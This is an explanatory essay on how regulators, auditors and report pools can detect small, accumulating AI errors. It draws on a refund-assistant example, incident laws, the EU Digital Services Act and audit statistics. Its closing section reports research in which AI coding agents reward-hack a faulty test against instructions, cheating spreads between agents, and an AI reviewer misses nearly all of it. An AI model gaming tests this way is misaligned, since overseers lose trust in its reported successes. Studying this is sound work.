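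relative risk = over-representation ÷ relative reporting rate

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The relative reporting rate is the group's number of reports per harmful event divided by the average number. An upper limit on the relative reporting rate therefore gives a lower limit on the relative risk.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users but files 17.5% of reports, which is 1.75 times its share of users. If its members report errors at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user, their risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. For example, if 20,000 errors lead to 1,000 reports, there is one report for every 20 errors overall. The group files at most one report for every 16 errors, so its 175 reports represent at least 2,800 errors. That is at least 14% of all errors, or 1.4 times the group's share of users.

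A news story that tripled everyone's willingness to report wouldn't affect the result, because each group's share would stay the same. But the result depends heavily on the limit of 1.25, which the reports can't confirm. If the group reported twice as readily as average, its risk would be only 0.875 times the average.

Customers who write in a second language are probably less likely than others to complain. If they complained half as often per error, they would still file about 43% of the complaints, more than four times their share of customers. Reluctance to report therefore makes harm to a group harder to detect, but it doesn't cause false alarms about that group.

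More fundamentally, the comparison only detects unequal harm. If the assistant underpaid every group at the same rate, each group's share of complaints would match its share of customers, and the comparison would show no difference, however much money the shop kept. The shop could look for some of these errors by grouping refunds by product or software version, though this would still miss an error that affected all refunds equally. If a new version handled 10% of refunds but attracted 40% of complaints, the shop would know to check that version.

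### Testing as the reports arrive

Checking after every new report can produce a false result by luck, as repeated audits can, and so can testing many groups. Dai and colleagues tried several tests that allow for both problems. The one that seems most useful works like a series of bets. Each group has a score that starts at 1, and every report multiplies it by:

1 + stake × (membership − threshold share)

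Membership is 1 if the person reporting belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The threshold share is the group's share of users multiplied by the factor of over-representation the administrator wants to detect. For the second-language customers, a factor of 1.75 gives a threshold share of 17.5%. With a stake of 1, each complaint from the group multiplies the score by 1.825 and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.825.

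If the group's true share of complaints were 17.5% or less, the score wouldn't grow on average, and it would have at most a 1 in 400 chance of ever reaching 400, no matter how often the shop checked it. If the shop tested 20 groups and investigated any whose score reached 400, the chance of any false alarm would be at most 20 in 400, or 5%. Dividing the permitted risk among the groups in this way is called a Bonferroni correction.

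In the refund example, about 15 of the first 25 complaints would come from second-language customers, which would raise their score to roughly 1,200. The shop receives 25 complaints in three days. Testing 200 groups instead of 20 would raise the required score to 4,000, but reaching it would take only about eight more complaints. Dai and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each report. Their method would probably take somewhat longer here, but the administrator wouldn't have to guess a good stake.

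### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first applied their tests to real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used the reports in the order they arrived and compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. With the threshold set at twice a group's share of vaccinated people, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Two other tests flagged the men after 34 and 69 reports, and the boys after 256 and 530.

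This is fast, but the researchers already knew which side effect to examine, since doctors had published individual cases in early 2021. An administrator searching for every possible side effect would need a stricter correction and probably more reports.

The mortgage experiment used real decisions by three large US lenders in 2019 but simulated the reports. The news organisation The Markup had earlier found racial disparities in approvals even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues defined the harm as refusing a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They assumed that only refused applicants would report, and tried three patterns of reporting. The table gives the average number of reports the betting test needed before it flagged its first group.

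| Over-representation tested | Healthier finances, more likely to report | Everyone refused reports | Weaker finances, more likely to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 times | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 times | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 times | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The groups flagged by the betting test averaged between 1.65 and 1.98 times the overall rate of harm. That is reassuring, because in all three patterns at least one group reported more than 1.25 times as readily as average, and in one pattern a group reported 2.7 times as readily. A faster, approximate test needed far fewer reports but tended to flag less severely harmed groups. In one setting, their average risk was only 1.05 times the overall rate, though this figure is far from the neighbouring results.

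The test takes much longer as the threshold approaches the group's true over-representation, and it takes longer for small groups. At 250 complaints a month, the shop would need more than three years to collect 9,977. Pooling therefore suits trivial errors best when one group fares much worse than the rest, as the second-language customers do. Heart inflammation and a refused mortgage are much harder to overlook than a missing $12, so neither experiment shows whether people would report trivial errors often enough for pooling to work.

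### Ten incidents and two laws

Even a clear pattern may not meet the legal definition of an incident that a company must report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined this problem by drawing up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They based the criteria on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance, then applied them to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert, while three required no action.

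The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. They were harder to apply to gradual harm. In one case, users of xAI's chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while all of them together would rate 4 or 5. Even one such image is not trivial to the person in it, but the case still shows the problem of harms adding up. Another case concerned the hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week who show signs of a mental health crisis.

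Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and judged them against their own criteria, so the exercise can't show how often reporting rules fail. But it makes the reasons for failure easier to see, and they found the same weaknesses in two existing laws.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". It counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The refund assistant would take 139 years to cost customers $1 billion, and even then the loss wouldn't come from a single incident. Some other reporting triggers have lower thresholds. One requires no injury, but it applies to a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

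The California Legislature also told the state's Office of Emergency Services to let the public report critical safety incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the office to report to legislators each year, starting January 1, 2027, on the incidents it has reviewed. This channel is unlikely to reveal a pattern of small incidents, even though it resembles report pooling, because it only covers incidents that are already critical.

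The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a misclassification or a large drop in accuracy can be an incident, but a provider must report it only if it leads to one of these harms. The Commission says this "filtering function" keeps authorities from receiving information that requires no action.

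Gomez and colleagues conclude that the Act has no working method for detecting patterns across incidents. That seems right for small random errors, but the draft guidance does cover some patterns of discrimination. Under that guidance, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable if it is significant and large-scale, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. A system that underrated 1 in 200 applicants at random wouldn't fit any of the examples. The Act also has a category for "widespread infringement" across several EU countries, but the European Commission says companies have to report one only if it is already a serious incident.

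These duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Incident reporting is now due to start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists as a draft. The refund assistant would be exempt anyway because it isn't high-risk.

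Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and sent its first requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI told European regulators about its models' July attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the company had to report that incident but might not have to report future ones. If the duty might not cover another attack like this one, it is unlikely to cover gradual harm.

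### Adding up incidents with the same cause

Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period, then judging the severity of the whole group. The cause could be a technical fault, something the model can do, or the setting where people use it. For the shop, 250 complaints about an unjustified restocking fee would become one incident. But to find the full loss, the shop would also have to search its records for everyone who paid the fee without complaining.

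Grouping brought both the Grok images and the mental health cases up for escalation, but the criteria require a severity of at least 4. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that neither case reached 4 in any single category of harm on their quantified scale. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no good way to combine the scores or to rate distress or emotional dependence. The decision to escalate therefore relied partly on judgement.

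The EU already has a rule for grouping incidents in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and other financial firms must report major technology incidents. Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria for a major one. Most firms must check for such groups every month. Gomez and colleagues list thresholds that include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a financial impact above €100,000.

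Suppose a bank's AI assistant made the same mistakes as in the shop example, but in euros. No single €12 underpayment would come close to the financial threshold, but repaying them all would cost €600,000 a month and pass €100,000 in five days. If each error affected a different client, the number of clients affected would pass 100,000 in the third month. A rule like DORA's could therefore require the bank to report thousands of individually trivial errors to a regulator.

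Applying DORA's rule to AI presents two difficulties. DORA covers events that compromise a firm's network and information systems, so wrong answers from an assistant that otherwise runs normally may not count. The firm must also trace the errors to the same apparent cause. That is easy for a wrongly programmed fee but much harder for a language model that misreads customers in many different ways, and a company wanting to avoid reporting could argue that the mistakes were unrelated.

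### Tolerances for continuous harm

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. A chatbot that reinforces delusions in a small share of conversations does so every day, in many countries at once. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". If their existence alone triggers reports, the reports never stop and regulators learn to ignore them. If it doesn't, regulators may never hear about the harm.

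One proposal is to set a tolerance, a rate of harm above which the company or regulator must act. Financial firms already compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. The Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, the trigger could be a sudden jump in harm, a sustained increase or a rate above a fixed limit.

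The shop could apply this to its complaints. If they arrive independently at an average of 250 a month, the monthly total will usually fall between about 220 and 280. If the shop investigated whenever the total reached 300, it would have a false alarm less than once in 50 years. If the error rate doubled, the shop would expect about 500 complaints a month and would almost certainly notice within a month. Unlike the comparison between groups, watching the total works when an error affects everyone equally.

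It is more vulnerable to changes in reporting, though. A news story about the shop could push complaints past 300 while the error rate stayed the same, and a hard-to-find complaint form could keep them below 300 while errors rose. The shop also has to allow for growth, since it should expect twice as many complaints if it handles twice as many refunds. A random sample of refunds would measure the error rate better, and complaints could help the shop decide when to take an extra sample and which refunds to include.

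### Choosing the baseline

The baseline can determine whether a tolerance has any effect. The limits below are invented, and the shop's current error rate is 0.5%.

| Tolerance | Does the shop exceed it now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% above last month's error rate | No | Errors can grow by 9% a month without an alarm |
| 20% above the current rate, or 0.6% | No | It accepts a loss of $7.2 million a year as normal |
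| The error rate of human staff, say 1% | No | The staff may have done the job badly |
| A fixed rate of 0.1% | Yes, by five times | Someone has to justify the number |
| A total loss of $500,000 a month | Yes | A large shop can exceed it with a very low error rate |

A moving baseline seems the worst choice for gradual harm. If the error rate grew by 9% a month, it would rise from 0.5% to 1.4% in a year without exceeding the tolerance. A fixed limit on the rate prevents this but allows the total loss to grow with the business. A shop that tripled its refunds at the same error rate would cost its customers $1.8 million a month and still be within a tolerance of 0.6%. Limits on both the rate and the total would cover both problems. The shop would also need a limit for each large group of customers, because the overall rate of 0.5% hides the 3% rate for those who write in a second language.

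Gomez and colleagues warn that, without common standards, developers will in effect choose their own baselines. The Bank of England lets firms set their own tolerances, but it supervises those firms closely and can challenge their choices. A shop that set its own limit would have an obvious reason to make it generous. A regulator wouldn't have that motive, but it would need the shop's data to choose a sensible limit. For many chatbot harms, nobody yet has enough data to know what rate is normal.

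### Who runs the pool and who counts the uses

The company that operates a system is in the best position to collect reports about it. It can see when a software update caused a problem and can reverse the update. But it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside organisation can publish what it finds, but it may know almost nothing about the system beyond the reports. Dai and colleagues give the example of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which collected data from volunteers on YouTube's recommendations. The study found that the algorithm was disproportionately responsible for videos that people regretted watching, especially among people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it changed the algorithm as a result. Outside projects also tend to depend on temporary funding, and several have closed.

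An outside organisation would struggle to turn reports into rates as well, because it needs to know how many people use the system and how many belong to each group. Dai and colleagues could test the vaccine reports because the US government tracks vaccination by age and sex, and the mortgage decisions because lenders must publish their decisions. AI companies have no general duty to publish comparable figures. Many don't record their users' race or age, so a regulator might have to estimate the size of each group from surveys.

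The administrator also needs a way to reject false reports. Online crowds sometimes flood products with bad reviews, and a similar campaign could make a harmless system look dangerous or hide a real pattern. The shop can check that each complaint matches a refund. A search engine could ask for a screenshot, but people can fake those easily.

Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory for the most serious AI risks because developers see the warning signs but have little incentive to disclose them. The argument applies at least as well to small errors, which outsiders are even less likely to notice. A law could require large companies to tell regulators how many times each product version was used each month, without requiring them to hand over any conversations. Regulators could use these totals as the denominator for a rate of harm, but the totals wouldn't be broken down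 by group.

### When companies define harm differently

OpenAI has published the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic's researchers have measured the share of conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs. These figures measure different things, and they would be hard to compare even if the harm were the same, because one counts users and the other counts conversations. Suppose a million people each have ten conversations a week with a chatbot, and 1,000 of them have one harmful conversation. Then 0.1% of users are harmed, but only 0.01% of conversations are harmful. A company could therefore appear ten times safer than an equally safe competitor by counting conversations instead of users.

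A company can also easily meet a tolerance by narrowing its definition of an error. If the shop counted only underpayments of $15 or more, its official error rate would fall from 0.5% to zero, but no customer would receive more money. Banks faced a similar problem with operational losses, which regulators could monitor against common tolerances only after banks had agreed on categories and reported them consistently. Gomez and colleagues therefore want AI companies to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set tolerances. A regulator could probably define an underpaid refund quickly. Deciding when a chatbot has harmed someone's grip on reality will take much longer. Until then, a regulator could at least require each company to keep its own definition fixed, so that the company's rates can be compared over time.

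## The case for regulating the system instead of its individual decisions

A shop that watches its complaint rate acts only after customers have lost money. Lawsuits, repayment schemes and most audits of random samples come even later. Some legal scholars think correcting errors afterwards, even in bulk, is too late. They want the law to govern how a company designs, tests and runs the system that makes the errors.

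In the refund example, suppose a rule had required the shop to test the assistant on each large group of customers before launch. In 2,000 test refunds for customers writing in a second language, the shop would have expected to find 60 underpayments, compared with four or five in 2,000 for everyone else. Lowering the first group's error rate to match everyone else's would have prevented about 27,800 errors and saved customers $333,000 every month. The remaining errors would still cost customers about $267,000 a month, so the shop would need other forms of oversight too.

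### Choices upstream of any single case

The argument comes largely from debates about content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform removes. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School argues that lawmakers and scholars wrongly picture moderators as judges who apply rules to one post after another. That picture makes better appeals for users seem the obvious way to hold a platform to account. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre" because the most important decisions are made before any individual case arises.

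Suppose a platform's software removes any post it rates as at least 90% likely to break the rules. Lowering the threshold to 80% would remove more harmful posts but also more innocent ones. Someone can appeal to get an innocent post back, but the appeal can't show whether 80% was a sensible choice, because that depends on how many harmful posts the lower threshold caught and how accurate the software is in each language. Cory Doctorow's newsletter Pluralistic (2022) mentions a real case in which enforcement of a ban on mask advertisements blocked volunteers who were making masks. Restoring one volunteer's post wouldn't fix the rule or the software.

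The shop faces a similar choice. If it makes the assistant stricter about accepting what customers say, it will pay fewer fraudulent claims but underpay more honest customers. An employee who refunds a missing $12 does not change how strict the assistant is.

Douek wants structural and procedural rules that reach these earlier choices, with continuous supervision. Kate Klonick, a law professor whose earlier work Douek criticises, replies in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that scholars had described moderation as a system for years. She argues that Douek sets up a false choice, because individual decisions are parts of the system and nobody can understand the whole without them. She also fears that Douek's framing could undo appeal rights that took years to win. She objects to Douek's proposal for a new agency because it would give the government power over the least visible parts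 of online speech.

Klonick seems right that a regulator needs both kinds of evidence. The pattern among second-language customers might first show up in their complaints. Her worry about government power is much weaker for refunds, where an agency would mostly check sums, than for a search engine's answers about politics.

### Harm to society and the example of environmental law

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Beyond the individual* (2021). She distinguishes collective harm, the sum of the harms to a group's members, from societal harm, which damages an interest that everyone shares. A biased facial recognition system harms the people it discriminates against. It also damages the interest that everyone, including people it never scans, has in living in a society that treats people equally.

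Individual rights protect that wider interest poorly. Like the refund customers, people may not notice the harm, or may lose too little to make a challenge worthwhile, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. They may also consent to a practice that benefits them but harms others, for example by sharing data that helps a company target someone else. Harm to society often builds up slowly, through repeated use of AI by many organisations, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible.

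Pollution has many of the same features, and EU environmental law applies without proof that anyone was personally injured. Smuha would adapt three of its mechanisms to AI. A public body would have to publish an impact assessment and invite comments before it bought or built a system that could affect society. An agency modelled on the European Environment Agency would publish independent information about AI's effects. Members of the public would have a right to information about public AI systems and a say in decisions to use them, and they could go to court if an authority ignored the rules. Smuha suggests exploring similar rights against private companies whose systems shape public life.

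By these definitions, the refund losses are collective harm, and comparing them with pollution adds little beyond the threshold problem. The comparison fits the loss of free websites much better, since a reader who never sees an AI Overview still loses something when a travel blog closes. Harm to the rule of law is harder to measure than pollution, though, because agencies have no instrument for it comparable to those that measure chemicals in a river. Smuha acknowledges this and proposes breaking such interests into more concrete elements.

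Sylvia Lu's *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* groups small, unseen AI harms by whether they affect privacy, autonomy, equality or safety. Lu compares laws in the United States, the EU and Japan and finds that they either miss some of these harms or fail to consider how they accumulate. Lu therefore proposes requiring companies to assess and address the compounded harm. Lu thinks such assessments often overlook differences between people, so the proposal also includes individual rights over AI systems and a requirement that companies disclose harms. This combination largely avoids Klonick's objection because it keeps individual rights alongside supervision of the system.

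### How the Digital Services Act works

The EU already regulates large online services this way. Its Digital Services Act places the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least about 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces the rules against them, as EU Law Analysis (2025) explains.

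The company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and people's well-being. The assessment must cover the service's design and algorithms as well as what users do with them.

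The company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It might redesign a feature, change its recommendation algorithm or hire more moderators. The Act sets no maximum error rate.

An independent auditor checks each year whether the company has met its duties. The company chooses and pays the auditor. It must publish the audit report and its own risk assessment, but can remove confidential details. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks or test whether the company's measures are adequate. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data publicly accessible on the service, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

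The Act also requires all but the smallest platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict content, and to send the explanation to a public database. The eight largest social media platforms submitted 353 million entries in the database's first 100 days. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed those entries and found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's. The database records only restrictions, so it can't show how often a platform wrongly leaves harmful content up. A similar database of refunds could reveal the gap between language groups, but only if each entry recorded the customer's language and enough detail to recalculate the refund.

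### Appeals and dispute bodies

The Act keeps the individual review that Douek criticises. Users have at least six months to challenge a moderation decision free of charge, and the platform can't let software alone decide the outcome. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that people must supervise the complaint system as a whole but needn't review every decision, which would make even the right to appeal partly a rule about systems.

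A user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This costs the user little or nothing, but the platform doesn't have to accept the result.

According to the Commission, users had challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures by early 2026, and platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30%. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

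Fifty million reversals are good evidence that appeals aren't just for show. But neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people mainly appeal decisions they think are wrong. A reversal also doesn't require the platform to change whatever caused the mistake.

### Fines and changes by December 2026

The Commission's fines against X, Temu and AliExpress total €870 million. The first was €120 million against X in late 2025. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that regulators considered X's blue checkmarks deceptive and likely to expose users to scams. X has asked an EU court to annul the decision, with support from the US Justice Department. X still proposed corrective measures, which the Commission accepted in July 2026, according to *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026).

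The fine against Temu, an online marketplace, is a better test of the argument for regulating systems. In May 2026 the Commission fined it €200 million for inadequately assessing how illegal products could harm consumers, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026). The poor assessment was itself the violation, so the Commission didn't have to identify injured customers. Two months later the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, calls this the largest penalty yet under the Act.

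Temu has agreed to change how it manages risk. It plans to analyze its marketplace, use "reliable metrics" to test whether its safeguards work, and check whether its recommendations spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan in October and gave Temu four months to carry it out. These changes are procedural, and it's too early to know whether fewer dangerous products will reach customers.

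In November the Commission issued preliminary findings against Temu in a second case, over its failure to reduce the risk. Rijo (2026), in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*, reports that the company penalised individual stores but not the traders behind them, so a trader with several stores could keep selling. This shows the weakness of correcting cases one at a time.

A case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram is a closer example of harms that are trivial individually. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, estimates that millions of deceptive advertisements produced billions of impressions in the EU. Most of those impressions presumably cost nobody anything, while a few led to severe losses. The Commission says the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual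 assessments. Meta can still contest the findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

One of the clearest changes for ordinary users so far is in how they make individual complaints. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's promise to make it easier to report content and challenge moderation decisions on both platforms.

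Enforcement has been slow for an approach meant to prevent harm. According to a European Commission list, the AliExpress proceedings opened in March 2024, 28 months before the fine. The refund assistant would have cost customers $16.8 million in that time. A duty to assess risks can prevent errors only if companies take it seriously before a regulator intervenes.

### AI search and chatbots

None of the three fines concerned an AI system's answers, but the Commission has used the Act to question companies about such answers. In March 2024 it asked Google Search, Bing and six other services how they were managing the risks of generative AI, including false answers. Two months later it ordered Microsoft to provide information about the AI features in Bing.

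Google's AI Overviews appear in Google Search, one of the first 19 services to qualify for the strictest rules, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023). Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using the Act's researcher access to study whether the overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could also use such access to better estimate how many searches show an overview.

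On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The European Commission classified it as a search engine. Its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for those rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so the new duties haven't yet had time to reduce errors.

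It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT they cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web, but they think it may still count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. If it doesn't count, the Act could largely miss the gradual reinforcement of delusions, which happens in long conversations.

The Act's appeals, dispute bodies and decision database cover moderation decisions by platforms, not search engines, so someone who gets a wrong answer from ChatGPT's search function can't use them. That makes the Act's system-level duties its most useful part for AI answers, but only for certain errors. Unreliable health advice could count as a risk to public health, while a wrong museum date would almost certainly fall outside the listed risks.

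### Vague duties and audits of paperwork

The phrase "reasonable, proportionate and effective" gives a company little guidance on how many errors are too many. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that an audit needs a measurable specification, which AI safety often lacks. Their example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found racial disparities in how often it wrongly labelled people as high risk. The developer replied that the software was fair by another measure, which compares how well its scores match actual reoffending in each group. An auditor would have to choose between the two measures before deciding whether COMPAS passed.

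Defenders of a broad duty can reply that it covers problems legislators didn't foresee. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the Act's reference to mental well-being could easily cover a chatbot that reinforces delusions. This reply is much weaker for refunds, because a regulator could set a maximum error rate.

Vague duties also make it easier to pass an audit with good paperwork. Suppose the shop has a written procedure for reviewing refund errors, and managers sign a report every month. An auditor who checks only these documents may find everything in order while customers lose $600,000 a month. EU audit rules allow auditors to test algorithms directly, and an auditor who recalculated a random sample of refunds would soon find the problem. But the shop would have an incentive to hire an auditor who checks only the documents.

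### Relying on the company's own account

A company can also leave a high-risk system out of its assessment. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned its chatbot Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images with Grok. One of X's reports had rated the spread of such material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The European Commission's investigation is still open.

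Defenders of the Act accept that a company's first assessment may contain mistakes. Once it is published, auditors, researchers and the Commission can check its specific claims, and the company can correct its mistakes in the next assessment. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) calls this process a "virtuous loop".

The Temu case gives this reply some support. The Commission could compare Temu's account, which relied on general information about its industry, with outside evidence from a mystery shopping exercise. That exercise showed that customers were very likely to come across unsafe or otherwise non-compliant products, including baby toys. But if the Commission's preliminary findings about Meta are right, four rounds of assessment did little to reduce the risk of scams. Repeated reports probably help only when someone outside the company collects evidence and can make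 the company act on it.

### No payment to the people harmed

Fines under the Act go to the EU budget, so a customer who bought a dangerous toy on Temu gets no share of the €200 million fine.

The Act lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach, and consumer associations can bring representative actions. Defenders can therefore argue that the Act leaves compensation to procedures better suited to it. But evidence of a poor risk assessment doesn't show who lost money as a result. If a regulator proved that the shop had never tested its assistant on second-language customers, it could order the shop to start testing, but those customers would still need the refund records to recover their $12.

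## What samples, complaints and automated review each miss

Someone has to find small errors before a court, an agency or the company itself can act on them. Auditors draw random samples, report pools collect complaints, and a company can also have a second AI system review every record. In the refund example so far, the problem has been fairly easy to detect with the first two methods, because the worst-served customers made up a tenth of the total. Both methods have more trouble detecting errors that affect a smaller group.

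### One customer in a hundred

Suppose the assistant handles gift cards badly. The 1% of customers who paid with one get too little back 20% of the time, and everyone else 0.3% of the time. The overall error rate is then:

(1% × 20%) + (99% × 0.3%) = 0.497%

The shop's overall figures look the same as before, but gift-card customers now suffer 20,000 of the month's 49,700 errors, or about 40%.

A random sample of 2,000 refunds would contain only about 20 from gift-card customers, perhaps 4 of them wrong, and about 6 errors among everyone else. Counting errors alone would give a rate of 0.5%. An auditor who also noted how each customer had paid would have good reason to be suspicious, since 4 of the 10 errors would almost never come from 1% of customers by chance. But 4 errors in 20 refunds are consistent with any error rate from about 6% to 44%, and the group stands out only because its error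 rate is so high. If that rate were 3%, still ten times everyone else's, the sample would more often than not contain no errors from the group.

Complaints reveal this pattern better. The shop receives 50 complaints in six days, and if every underpaid customer were equally likely to complain, about 20 of the first 50 would come from gift-card customers. Even a strong reluctance to complain wouldn't hide the pattern. Gift-card customers' share of complaints would fall to 1% only if they were about one sixty-seventh as likely as other customers to complain about an error.

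Proving that a small group is safe takes far more checking than spotting that it's in trouble. DeVadoss shows that, when an auditor samples in proportion to use, a guarantee for one group costs:

total checks = checks the group needs on its own ÷ the group's share of use

In his example, the limit is a 5% failure rate. If the system fails 2% of the time for a group, it needs 312 checks within that group to have an 80% chance of passing. For a group with 1% of the use, that means 31,200 checks in all. If the system failed 15% of the time for that small group and 2% for everyone else, an ordinary audit of 400 cases would approve it 85% of the time. An audit of 1,600 would almost always approve it, because the overall failure rate is below the limit and a larger sample measures that rate more precisely.

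If the shop recorded how each customer paid, the auditor could avoid most of these checks by drawing 312 refunds directly from the gift-card group. But someone would first have to suspect gift cards. An auditor who wanted the same guarantee for each of a hundred such groups would again need 31,200 checks, and probably more, since testing many groups calls for a stricter standard.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found a problem that didn't show in the overall figures. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But when the audit examined each stage separately, it found five disparities. Women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate for mid-salary jobs and 76% for full-time jobs.

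### Errors with a common cause

The binomial bounds that auditors use treat errors in different cases as independent. This is roughly true of a clerk's occasional slips but often false for software, because a bad update can underpay everyone it affects until somebody reverses it.

Suppose one faulty update causes all 50,000 underpayments on a single day of a 30-day month, so that 15% of that day's refunds are wrong. An auditor who checks 2,000 refunds from one randomly chosen day has a 29 in 30 chance of finding nothing. The usual formula would then put the error rate below 0.15%, when the true rate for the month is more than three times as high. Statisticians correct for checks that come in clusters:

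effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of checks, m is the number in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. If the auditor checked 2,000 refunds in batches of 50 and the correlation was 0.1, the sample would be equivalent to only about 340 independent checks.

Drawing the 2,000 refunds at random from the whole month solves this problem, whatever caused the errors, but it wouldn't show what the next update will do. A company that deploys one system everywhere faces one large risk instead of many small ones, so a good month is weaker evidence about the next than the sample size suggests.

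AI agents that work together can also copy one another's errors. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents saw a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

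In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

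An auditor who tested one of these agents alone would badly underestimate how often it cheats in a team, and a sample from an early round would miss most of the later increase in cheating. Automatic checks wouldn't help much, because the cheats passed the visible tests and the system recorded them as successes. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

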